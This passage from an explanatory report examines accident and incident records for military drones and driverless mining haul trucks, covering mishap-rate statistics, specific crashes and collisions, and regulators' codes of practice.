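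Two more Watchkeepers fell into the sea off Wales within seven weeks of each other in early 2017 (The Register, *Two drones, two crashes in two months*, 2017). Janes attributes one of the later crashes to a probable computer failure in the flight-control system that left a backup component not working. Lieutenant General Felton, reporting on the second 2017 crash, wrote that the Ministry of Defence and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the system. A crew that doesn't fully understand its software will find it hard to judge which safeguards it can safely override.

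### Aircraft designed to fly with less pilot input

The US Air Force is now testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A that October. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) quotes an Anduril executive as saying there was "no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes. That was already true of Watchkeeper and Global Hawk. The bigger change is that a person can hand over more of the task.

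In one test, a person on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A's autonomy software for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. In another, a crewed F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, 2026). A fighter pilot must also fly their own aircraft, so they can't watch the drone as closely as a ground crew can. The Air Force aims to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, 2026).

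One of these aircraft, a YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off from General Atomics' airfield in California on 6 April 2026, injuring nobody. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to autopilot software that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot needs both to work out how far to move the control surfaces, and a wrong value can make it push the nose too far up or down. There is little time to correct this close to the ground.

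This was a wrong state estimate, the kind of error that also destroyed Hitomi and Schiaparelli. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault was in a newly designed autopilot built for the prototype. The company's public explanation is much less detailed than the Watchkeeper inquiry. It omits the timed sequence of events, why the calculation went wrong and whether an operator tried to step in.

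Flights resumed on 20 May with corrected software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said the response supported the Air Force's policy of accepting more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). The policy is reasonable for an aircraft with nobody on board, provided the tests include the conditions that will matter in operations, such as a lost link.

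By December 2026, the YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in a test (Singsit, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, 2026). An older drone that loses its link usually abandons its task and flies home. A jet that can continue without its pilot needs a more complicated rule that sets how long it may carry on, when it must turn back, and whether it may still fire a weapon that a person approved before the link failed.

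## How often military drones crashed, and why the rate fell

Accident statistics can show how often drones crash, which individual lost-link accidents can't. But like the count of lost Predators, these statistics mostly cover flying under a pilot's control.

### From lost aircraft to crashes per hour

The earliest records are counts of aircraft lost. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force flew jet-powered reconnaissance drones on more than 3,400 sorties and lost more than 500 drones, or about one for every six flights. Many were lost to enemy fire, so this is not an accident rate. In the 1960s, Navy destroyers used a small radio-controlled helicopter called DASH to drop torpedoes. The Navy lost more than half of the roughly 750 it bought, but that total doesn't show how many hours each one flew before it was lost.

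A useful rate needs a measure of exposure, the amount of activity over which failures are counted. For aircraft this is usually flight hours:

mishap rate = mishaps ÷ hours flown × 100,000.

The mishaps are usually Class A, the US military's most serious category. A Class A mishap kills or permanently disables someone, destroys the aircraft, or causes damage above a set cost.

Some early military drones had very high mishap rates. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) cites lifetime figures up to 2003 of 334 mishaps per 100,000 hours for the Navy and Marine Corps' Pioneer, 55 for the Army's Hunter and 32 for the Air Force's Predator. The Air Force's overall rate was slightly under two. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service told Congress that drones had 100 times the accident rate of crewed aircraft. That is the right order of magnitude for the Pioneer, but the Predator's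 rate was only about 16 times the Air Force's overall rate.

### How much a few crashes can establish

These early rates are imprecise because they are based on small numbers of crashes. A hypothetical drone model with 15 crashes in 75,000 flight hours would have a rate of 20 per 100,000 hours. With the same aircraft and crews but different luck, there might have been 10 crashes or 20, giving a rate of about 13 or 27.

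If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For 15 observed crashes, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number is about 8.4 to 24.7. Dividing by 75,000 hours gives a rate of about 11 to 33 crashes per 100,000 hours. The top of that range is three times the bottom, and the range accounts only for random variation. If one bad batch of engines caused five of the crashes, those five were not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger.

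A record with no crashes has an uncertainty too. The chance of seeing none is

probability of no mishaps = exp(−rate per hour × hours flown).

The chance of seeing no mishaps falls to 5 per cent when the true rate multiplied by the hours flown is about 3. After a period with no mishaps, the upper 95 per cent limit on the rate is therefore roughly 3 divided by the hours flown, which statisticians call the rule of three. A drone that has flown 10,000 hours without a mishap could still have a true rate of 30 per 100,000 hours, about as bad as the early Predator. Showing that the rate is below 3 per 100,000 hours would take 100,000 hours without a mishap.

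The rule applies to a claim the Air Force made in 2014. Stanley's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* gives the Global Hawk a five-year mishap rate of zero. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) reports that the aircraft had flown 206,974 hours in total by 2017. Even with no mishaps in all those hours, the upper limit would be about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. The five years covered only part of that total, so the limit was higher. The zero rate therefore could not show that the Global Hawk was safer than an average crewed aircraft.

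### The fall from 23 to about 3

Nullmeyer and colleagues counted the Predator's Class A mishaps themselves and found a rate of 23 for fiscal years 1997 to 2003 and less than 11 for 2004 to 2006. The rate of 32 they cite for the earlier years comes from another team's review, which counted from the aircraft's introduction.

Later figures come from Taranto's (2013) master's thesis, *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, and from news reports such as AVweb's *Accident Rates*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* and Air Force Times (2024).

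| Period | Aircraft | Mishaps per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | Predator | 23 | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| 2004–2006 | Predator | Under 11 | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| 2009 | Predator | 7.5 | AVweb |
| Lifetime, to about 2012 | Predator | 7.58 | Taranto |
| Lifetime, to about 2012 | Reaper | 4.58 | Taranto |
| 2011 | All Air Force drones | 3.8 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
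| 2016 | All Air Force drones | 3.58 | Air Force Times |
| 2023 | All Air Force drones | 2.91 | Air Force Times |

A lifetime mishap rate falls slowly because it still includes the bad early years. Suppose a drone has 30 mishaps in its first 200,000 hours and 32 in the next 800,000. Its recent rate is 4 per 100,000 hours, but its lifetime rate is 6.2. So Taranto's lifetime figure for the Predator can be about twice the whole drone fleet's 2011 rate without contradicting it.

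The rate did not fall smoothly. In 2023 it was 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, the highest since 2016, compared with 1.18 for crewed aircraft. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) gives the Air Force's yearly counts of Class A drone mishaps: three in 2018, six in each of the next three years, four in 2022, nine in 2023, seven in 2024 and three by August 2025. With numbers this small, the rise from three to nine could be due to chance. Based on nine mishaps, the 95 per cent interval for the 2023 rate runs from 1.3 to 5.5. Drones probably still crashed more often than crewed aircraft that year, but one year's figures leave the size of the gap very uncertain.

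More recent Air Force figures cover all aircraft together. In 2025 the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, and its rate up to late May 2026 was the lowest of this decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

### What counts as a crash

Part of the decline comes from a rule change. In fiscal year 2010 the Air Force raised the cost threshold for a Class A mishap from $1 million to $2 million, and it has since risen to $2.5 million. Taranto's thesis covers 88 mishaps from 2006 to 2011 that involved human error, and classifies them all by the old thresholds to make the years comparable. This moved five mishaps, all from the last two years, from Class B to Class A, bringing the Class A total to 55. The new threshold had therefore removed roughly one in eleven Class A mishaps from the sample. That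 is enough to exaggerate the improvement around 2010, but it can't explain a fall in the rate from 23 to about 3, most of which came earlier.

Comparisons with private flying are even less reliable. The Air Force's supporters and critics have used at least three different accident rates for general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. Taranto gives 1 per 100,000 hours, AVweb gives 7.2 for 2009, and Stanley gives more than 12. Taranto's figure is close to the usual rate for fatal accidents alone. AVweb's appears to cover all accidents, and Stanley's may cover only a riskier part of general aviation, such as personal flying. Depending on which figure is used, the Predator's accident rate in 2009 was seven times that of general aviation, about the same, or lower.

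The last two comparisons also make the drones look safer than they were. US civil rules count an accident whenever an aircraft suffers substantial damage or someone is seriously hurt, but a drone could suffer substantial damage costing several hundred thousand dollars without the accident counting as Class A.

Jaussi and Hoffmann note that the Air Force Safety Center leaves out Class A mishaps caused directly by an enemy, so its figures are a poor guide to how many drones survive a war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) reports at least 45 Reapers lost in the war with Iran, out of about 185. By May the Air Force's own Reaper fleet had shrunk from 165 to about 135. The safety figures for late May list only 14 destroyed Air Force aircraft of all types, so they must leave out more than half of the roughly 30 Reapers the Air Force lost.

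Accidents can be hard to tell from combat losses. An official told the newspaper that some of the 45 crashed after their communications link failed, but did not say how many. If Iranian jamming broke a link, investigators would have to decide whether an enemy had caused the crash. The accident rate should include some of the 45, but not all of them.

### Equipment failed less, and crews made up the rest

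The best-known finding about Predator crashes is that the blame shifted from machines to people. Flight International reported that mechanical faults caused 12 of the 15 serious crashes from 1997 to 2003, and that human factors caused 12 of the 15 from 2004 to 2006. The study by Nullmeyer and colleagues gives the same figure for the later period, but it attributes nine of the early crashes to equipment and six to operators. A poorly designed control or display was also a cause in four of those six, so equipment played a part in 13 of the 15 early crashes.

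Of the later 15 mishaps, 12 were attributed to operators, two to maintenance workers and one to equipment. The Predator flew about twice as much in the second period, so these numbers don't show that the crews had become worse. The flight hours can be estimated from the mishap rates of 23 and 11.

| | 1997–2003 | 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated flight hours | 65,000 | 136,000 |
| Equipment or maintenance crashes | 9 | 3 |
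| The same per 100,000 hours | 14 | 2 |
| Operator-error crashes | 6 | 12 |
| The same per 100,000 hours | 9 | 9 |

Operators crashed Predators at about the same rate in both periods. Crashes caused by equipment and maintenance problems became much rarer, and chance alone would produce a drop that large less than one time in a hundred. As a result, operators caused a larger share of the crashes.

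This depends on investigators naming one main cause per crash, which they do not do consistently. Jaussi and Hoffmann describe a study of 15 Predator crashes between December 1999 and December 2003, many of which must be among Nullmeyer's first 15. It found human factors in 67 per cent, aircraft faults in 42 per cent and maintenance problems in 17 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because a crash can have several causes. Nullmeyer and colleagues found even wider disagreement across all types of drone. The Defense Science Board blamed human error for 17 per cent of mishaps, while another team found it in 68 per cent.

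Taranto's thesis examines human error more closely. Of the 149 Class A to C Predator and Reaper mishaps it covers, 88 (59 per cent) involved human error. Investigators had labelled each of these with codes for what went wrong, such as a skipped checklist step or poor supervision, using 573 codes in all.

"Human error" in these records often means an error by someone other than the pilot. Of the 69 Predator mishaps in the dataset, 33 were classed as maintenance and logistics and 31 as flight operations. Investigators cited organisational problems in 77 per cent of the Predator mishaps, more often than they cited the actions of the people directly involved. Most of the 19 Reaper mishaps were operational, and 13 of the 19 happened during landing.

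Taranto asked whether the two aircraft produced different kinds of error, since crews flew both from the same type of ground station. The only difference left after the statistical analysis was in organisational climate. Taranto concludes that standards for human performance should depend more on the ground station than on the aircraft. This is sensible design advice, but 19 Reaper mishaps are too few to show that the errors were the same. The coding was also somewhat subjective. When two specialists recoded 12 of the mishaps, they agreed only moderately with the original investigators on the broadest categories.

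### Which fixes worked

People in the Air Force have credited several changes for the decline. Ken Pascoe, a safety engineer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was due to "design and system re-engineering". Stanley credits changes in training, equipment and flight procedures, and notes that the Reaper has more backup systems than the Predator. Air Force Times (2018) linked the fall to operators getting more practice as flying hours grew. None of these sources measured how much each change contributed.

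Better equipment is the best-supported explanation for the fall in the crash rate. Early reviewers had worried about the Predator's engine and other systems, and failures of these kinds had become rare by 2006. Nullmeyer and colleagues think the early work on reliability was producing results. They do not compare aircraft with and without a particular fix, so their figures can't show which repairs mattered.

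More practice is a weaker explanation, at least for those years, because the average crew was becoming less experienced. The number of crew members trained each year grew from about 60 to 216 in 2006. The first Predator pilots had usually served at least two or three tours on other aircraft, but by then a typical new pilot had served one, and at least half of the new sensor operators, who work the cameras, came straight from basic training. The rate of crashes caused by operator error still stayed at about nine per 100,000 hours. Better procedures may have made up for the lost experience, but nobody tested that.

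Replacing the Predator, which the Air Force retired in March 2018, probably helped too. The service had 87 Class A drone mishaps in the decade to August 2025. The yearly counts from 2018 onwards add up to 44, which leaves 43 for the two or three years before. The sharp drop coincided with the retirement, although other things may have changed at the same time.

Longer flights could also lower the rate without making any part of a flight safer. A 20-hour patrol and a two-hour training flight each have one take-off and one landing, so the patrol spreads the risk of landing over ten times as many hours. Because so many of the Reaper's human-error mishaps happen at landing, a rate per landing would be a useful check.

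Mechanical failures still cause some crashes. The drone lost in the Mediterranean crashed because a retaining ring failed and the propeller fell off. The ring was about halfway to its scheduled replacement at 3,000 hours. Investigators noted that this type of ring had a "history of excessive wear and failure."

### Was the F-16 as bad at the same age?

The Air Force usually defends the drones' early crash record by saying that the F-16 fighter crashed just as often when it was new. If so, the record would have less to do with the lack of a pilot on board than with the problems of any new aircraft. Nullmeyer and colleagues support the comparison with a chart that lines up the two aircraft from the first year in which each flew more than 5,000 hours. That matches them by calendar age, but a fleet that flies more hours in a year gives its operators more chances to find faults.

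Jaussi and Hoffmann matched aircraft by total hours flown instead, using the Reaper. These are cumulative Class A rates per 100,000 hours:

| Total hours flown | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | Not reached |

The Reaper had a lower mishap rate than the F-16 throughout. At the last point compared, the rates correspond to about 40 mishaps for the Reaper and 77 for the F-16, a gap too large to be due to chance. Jaussi and Hoffmann also conclude that a drone like the Reaper can be about as safe as an F-22, but the evidence is thin, at about 14 mishaps against 13 at 225,000 hours. Their significance tests are also unsuitable because they treat rates as counts and reuse the same early crashes at every later point.

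The claim was originally about the Predator, whose mishap rate depends on whose count is used. The Safety Center data in Jaussi and Hoffmann's paper work out to about 27 mishaps per 100,000 hours when the Predator had flown 96,250 hours, nearly twice the F-16's rate at a similar point. Nullmeyer's count is lower, with a rate of 23 at about 65,000 hours and about 15 at 200,000, which is almost exactly the F-16's figure. The Predator therefore had a higher mishap rate than the F-16 at first and may have matched it by 2006.

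Some versions of the defence are wrong. Stanley writes that the F-16's early rate "spiked at 3.68", but the rate can't have peaked there if it averaged 15.2 over the first 100,000 hours. The figure looks more like an average over the fighter's whole life. Montgomery, a Predator commander, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was unfair to call the aircraft's rate high, because the fleet flew so much. Heavy flying explains a large number of crashes, but a rate per hour already accounts for it.

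Even a comparison at similar flight hours leaves out other differences between the aircraft. The F-16 reached its first million hours in the mid-1980s, when the whole Air Force crashed more often, and fighter pilots practise violent manoeuvres close to the ground. A Predator spent much of its time circling slowly, and the Reaper's designers could learn from the Predator. The comparison does show that a new aircraft can have a very high accident rate even with a pilot on board.

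### New, cheap and flown from a distance

The Predator entered service before it was fully developed. The Air Force acquired it through a programme for demonstrating new technology and, because of wartime demand, ordered large numbers in an early test configuration. Work on the ground station, manuals and training lagged behind. This haste accounts for much of the early accident rate.

A Predator also cost only about $4 million to $5 million and carried nobody, so commanders could reasonably take risks with it. On 29 March 2013 a crew in North Dakota was flying one over Afghanistan when a weather technician advised them to move it out of the area by 10:00 to avoid a storm. People at a base expected an attack, and the crew agreed to keep the aircraft there for up to 30 more minutes to support them. The crew began to move it away at 10:28. It flew into cloud, lightning probably damaged its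 electronics, and it crashed. The investigators did not blame human error. The decision to stay may well have been right, but the crash still counts in the accident rate.

Remote control also caused difficulties. On 7 June 2016 a crew in Nevada took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet, without noticing that its autopilot had a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. When they engaged the autopilot, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and used a command that switched off both the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the aircraft's speed. The pilot then returned to a checklist and missed the warnings, whereas a pilot in a cockpit might have felt the stall coming. The Reaper stalled and spiralled into the ground.

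The Reaper crashed with its link working, after a person had taken over from the automation, so the crash was closer to a failure of human control than of autonomy. To measure how well drones cope alone, investigators would need two numbers that the published mishap rates don't include: how many times a link failed for long enough to matter, and how many of those flights ended in a crash.

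## Driverless haul trucks: the closed site and its incident record

Unlike a drone in flight, a driverless truck can stop when it loses its radio link, and mining companies have rebuilt whole sites so that stopping is usually enough. The trucks' incident record is better evidence about unsupervised machines than the drones' accident rates, because software was driving in most of the incidents.

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock from excavators to crushers and dumps, and the largest weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded. Driverless trucks have worked at surface mines for more than ten years. In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues put the number of driverless haul trucks worldwide at 1,070 in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cited a forecast that the total would pass 1,800 by the end of 2025.

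GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 5,684 autonomous trucks for July 2026, including trucks that have the equipment to drive themselves but may not yet be using it. About two-thirds of them, 3,843, were in China, which had 562 in 2024 according to Mining Technology. The best-documented incidents, however, happened in Australia, where the fleet grew only from 927 to 1,024 between 2024 and 2025.

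### How a mine makes room for driverless trucks

Staff map the mine's roads, junctions, loading areas and dumps in the control system, using surveys of the ground. The system reserves each truck a stretch of road, called its permission line, and keeps every other driverless truck out of it. As the truck advances, the system extends the line in front and releases the road behind. If the system cannot extend the line, the truck has to stop before reaching the end of it.

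The line must be at least as long as the distance the truck needs to stop, which is roughly

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

Suppose a truck is moving at 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres per second, and takes one second to start braking. It stops in about 32 metres if the road has enough grip for it to decelerate at 3 metres per second squared, but needs about 73 metres on a wet road that allows only 1 metre per second squared.

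Permission lines keep driverless trucks apart, but people still drive water carts, graders, bulldozers and pickups on the same roads. Excavators also have an operator in the cab because no manufacturer has managed to automate loading, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

Each crewed vehicle carries a tracking unit that broadcasts its position. The control system draws a boundary around the vehicle, and a truck brakes if its lane crosses that boundary. A screen in the vehicle shows the driver where the trucks are and which road each one has reserved. The iron ore company Fortescue admits only vehicles with this kind of equipment and people with the relevant training. Each truck also has its own obstacle sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

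| Protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Surveyed map | The roads in the software match the roads on the ground |
| Permission line | Every driver keeps out of it, and the road has enough grip |
| Tracking unit | The unit is switched on and the radio network is working |
| Obstacle sensors | The truck detects the obstacle early enough to stop |
| Controlled entry | People follow the rules and lock the areas they are working in |

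Most of these protections depend on people. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote an example in which the drivers of light vehicles forgot to lock an area they were using, and driverless trucks drove into it. In 2018 an autonomous drill rig crossed a row of cones and came within about 15 metres of a crewed rig, because the boundary in the control system was wrong. Workers nearby saw this and asked the control room to stop the autonomous rig.

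A tracking unit can also endanger its driver without breaking down. In October 2018 a driverless truck stopped on a ramp, and staff opened a single lane so that others could pass. A worker climbed in, started the truck and drove it up the ramp manually. The tracking unit did not broadcast the truck's position until some time after starting, and nothing in the cab indicated the delay. Another truck was passing and could not stop in time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that every component worked as intended.

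A stopped truck may not be safe to approach. A truck in exception mode has braked because of a nearby condition, such as a vehicle too close to its path, and can drive off again when that condition ends. A truck in suspended mode is safe to approach. Lights on the truck show its mode, so a worker on foot has to look at them and know what they mean.

### One controller and about 25 trucks

Control-room staff assign work to the trucks, update the map, respond to alarms and answer requests to enter the trucks' area. In Todd Pascoe's 2020 doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, one controller says that one person looked after 25 trucks on average, with a colleague called a "builder", and describes the work as "relentless". If the controller divided an hour equally, each truck would get 2.4 minutes of attention. This is one person's account of one mine,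 so it may not be typical.

The ratio is harder to manage because a network failure or a rainstorm affects many trucks together, and the controller may suddenly have a dozen to deal with. If each of the 25 trucks needed attention 2 per cent of the time and their problems were independent, two or more would need help at once only about 9 per cent of the time.

Chirgwin, a researcher cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, observed several control rooms. Some controllers had expected automation to make their work easier but found that it made it harder. They often worked beyond their 12-hour shifts, and it was not unusual for them to go up to six hours without a break because nobody was there to take over. Mining companies have struggled to find enough controllers, which increases the workload of those they have and leads more of them to burn out.

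The mines save labour, since 25 crewed trucks would need 25 drivers on every shift. But the remaining work falls on a few people who have less information than the drivers had. A controller can't feel that a road has become slippery, so people in the pit have to report it before the controller can slow the trucks down. Many companies have moved their controllers from the mine to distant operations centres, which makes this harder.

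### Ten slides

Western Australia's mines regulator publishes short summaries of incidents so that other mines can learn from them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, most of them at the University of Queensland, examined 53 summaries about driverless haul trucks from January 2010 to May 2021. Ten described a truck losing its grip on a wet road.

In July 2017 an empty truck was descending a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels began to slide. Mines spray their roads to keep dust down, and someone had probably put too much water on this one. The truck braked to 9 kilometres an hour while staying in its lane. When it then left its programmed path, the software applied the brakes fully, and the truck slid sideways into a bank of earth. The slide lasted nine seconds, too short for a controller with two dozen other trucks to notice it and work out what to do.

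Engineers who studied the truck's data concluded that it had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that the design was right, because emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide. Braking makes a truck safe in most situations, but it may have made this one worse, because hard braking can lock the wheels and a truck with locked wheels can't steer.

On a 7-degree ramp, gravity also accelerates a truck downhill at about 1.2 metres per second squared. If the surface had allowed only 1 metre per second squared of braking, as in the earlier example, the truck would have gained speed with its brakes fully on, and no length of reserved road would have protected it. The real ramp must have had more grip, since the truck slowed down.

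Other slides were more serious. In May 2018 a truck slid down a ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side when it reached dry ground. After rain in March 2019, and again in February 2020, one driverless truck ran into another. Nobody was in the cabs. Human drivers skid too, and the summaries do not show whether they would have skidded less often on the same roads, but they would have had a chance to see that the road was wet and slow down.

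### Eighteen drivers in the way

In the most common kind of incident, described in 18 of the 53 summaries, someone drove a crewed vehicle into the stretch of road reserved for a driverless truck. The truck braked, but the two vehicles still collided in seven of these cases.

Several drivers had been using the screen that was supposed to keep them out of the way:

- In December 2014 a driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats when the vehicle came too close to a truck's lane. The vehicles stopped about 4 metres apart.
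- In January 2015 a driver could not find the truck's permission line on the screen and zoomed out to look for it. By then the truck was turning towards the vehicle, and they stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.
- In June 2019 a lighting tower was shining into the windscreen of a water cart at night. The driver checked the map instead, misread the truck's position and stopped 3 metres away from it.

A screen can show a driver what the driverless truck is about to do, which people could once judge by looking at the truck's driver. But near a junction, the screen takes the driver's eyes off the road. An audible warning might work better there, since the driver can hear it while looking ahead.

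In January 2018 a light vehicle drove straight through a junction less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked for it. The driver didn't stop or report the incident, which was discovered through replays. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably went ahead deliberately, trusting the truck to stop. That is plausible, because a haul truck is hard to miss at that distance, but a short summary can't establish what the driver was thinking. Relying on the trucks to stop would be dangerous even if their software never failed, since a truck on a wet road may brake at once and still slide into the junction.

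These numbers can't give an accident rate. The regulator published the summaries because other mines could learn from them, so serious incidents are probably overrepresented. The seven collisions out of 18 therefore don't mean that a driver who strays into a truck's path has a 39 per cent chance of being hit. The summaries also don't record exposure, such as the hours the trucks drove, and the fleet grew greatly over the period.

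### A junction that existed only in the software

The best-known of the seven collisions happened in August 2014, on a night shift at an open pit. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and drive around a loop to get into position under an excavator. The junction and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs, marked the junction on the ground, or told drivers what it was for.

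A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but did not realise the truck was about to turn across the road. When the driver saw it turning, he or she tried to swerve. The truck detected the water cart in its path, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the water cart's driver with minor injuries.

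The control system had correctly reserved the road for the truck, but a reservation only restricts vehicles that the system controls. The water cart's driver was following the road as it looked from the cab. The regulator blamed the mine's process for planning and assigning roads.

The next year, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) listed the failure to turn a virtual junction into a real one as a risk. A mine could guard against this by not activating a new junction in the software until someone has driven to it and confirmed that the signs are up. The check would take a few minutes each time, and mines change their roads often, so staff would constantly be tempted to skip it.

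### Trucks that set off again

Stopping protects people only until the truck moves again. In three further cases, trucks that had stopped around the time of a communications failure started moving again while someone or something was in the way.

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck was reversing at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine when it lost its Wi-Fi connection and stopped. When the connection returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it, and it stayed still. It then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some kind of failure involving the Wi-Fi link between the truck and the control room.

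They are surely right to call it a failure. A truck that has detected an obstacle should not then back into it, even though each part may have worked to its specification. The published account does not explain what released the truck, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the fault lay in the software, the restart procedure or a person's decision. The accident could have been fatal if an occupied pickup had been in the same place.

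In December 2019 two workers went to recover two trucks that had stopped after a communications trailer failed. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* sets out what happened:

1. The failed trailer reduced the network's coverage, and the trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not drive off by themselves.
2. In fact both trucks were still connected. They were in exception mode, because crewed vehicles nearby had lost contact and the control system was keeping a protective "bubble" around them.
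3. Staff gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last disconnected vehicle went off the system, its bubble disappeared.
4. The trucks no longer had a reason to stay stopped. They sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command while the workers were about to board.

One worker got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

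The control system had no information that people were on foot beside the trucks, and the trucks could not detect someone about to climb aboard. The workers had not noticed the mode lights, and earlier communications problems may have made them less wary. The regulator also criticised the ability of staff to override functions that were supposed to be critical safety controls.

Exception mode is reasonable for handling traffic, because a truck should be able to continue once a pickup has moved on, but it is a poor safeguard for someone working on the truck. That person needs a stop that stays in force until they release it, just as electricians put their own padlock on a switch before touching the wires.

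In its original summary of the incident, the regulator wrote that the two trucks had lost communication, but the later investigation found that this was wrong. A count based on such summaries can therefore put an incident under the wrong cause, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues had a fuller report for only a few of the 53 incidents.

The third case happened one August in the early 2020s at Goonyella, a Queensland coal mine owned by BHP and Mitsubishi. A Caterpillar truck was in position beside an excavator when communications failed. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications came back and the truck started reversing towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time. The truck hit the digging arm and damaged one of its hydraulic cylinders, but nobody was hurt.

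Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. The inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after communications failures. Jason Hill, a safety representative for the miners' union, wanted a stricter rule that would bar vehicles from operating in any area where a worker is on the ground.

Hill's rule would have prevented this collision if the control system could have detected that the operator had left the cab. In both the December 2019 and Goonyella cases, a truck resumed an old command after people had moved. Such a command may no longer be safe, so a truck should need a fresh check of the area before acting on it. These checks would slow the mine down after every dropout and give controllers more work just when many trucks are waiting, which may tempt them to clear the trucks without looking properly.

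### What the code of practice requires

Under Western Australia's 2015 code, a mine with driverless machines should be at least as safe as one with drivers, even when it loses communications. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends keeping driverless machines apart from crewed ones where possible and designing systems to shut down safely when a part fails. A company must also submit a plan to the regulator before it introduces the technology.

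Most of the code's provisions use the word "should", and a mine may meet its legal duties in another way if the result is at least as safe. Mine operators and equipment manufacturers helped write the code. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior inspector in the state, has defended this flexibility, arguing that it lets the technology develop.

Flexibility makes sense where mines differ, for example in their road layouts, but it is harder to justify for hazards that keep recurring in the same form. The 2015 code already listed the danger of someone restarting a truck remotely without a proper view of its surroundings. Four years later, two trucks drove off beside the workers who had come to fetch them. Those trucks restarted automatically, but a specific rule about restarting near people might have covered both cases.

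The code's reporting rules reflect the idea that a stopped truck is safe. A mine must report a truck that moves without a command or fails to stop when ordered to, but not one that fails to start. A near miss with another vehicle is only "potentially reportable", which leaves room for judgement and makes near-miss counts hard to compare between mines.

The code does not apply to remote operations centres, even though more and more controllers work there. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also criticise the existing guidance in general for paying too little attention to how people and the machines work together.

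The regulator has been reviewing the code to align it with newer safety laws and technology. WorkSafe WA's web page for the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, still referred to a 1994 law after its February 2025 update. A more general WorkSafe WA code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, dated August 2026, covers traffic plans and haul road design.

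### How much safer are driverless trucks?

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the overall rate of haul truck incidents, crewed and driverless together, fell by more than 90 per cent at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. They credit the analysis to Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*.

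The summary of that study, which covers 998 safety incidents recorded by the mine, gives a very different impression. Between the financial years 2014 and 2018, crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks averaged 866. For a truck that works 6,000 hours a year, that is about 5.2 incidents a year instead of 5.8, or roughly 11 per cent fewer.

Both figures could be correct, because they answer different questions. The 90 per cent compares the whole mine with itself a few years earlier, while the 11 per cent compares the two kinds of truck. These invented rates per million hours show how they could fit together:

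| | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| Last year | 140 | 130 |
| Average | 970 | 865 |

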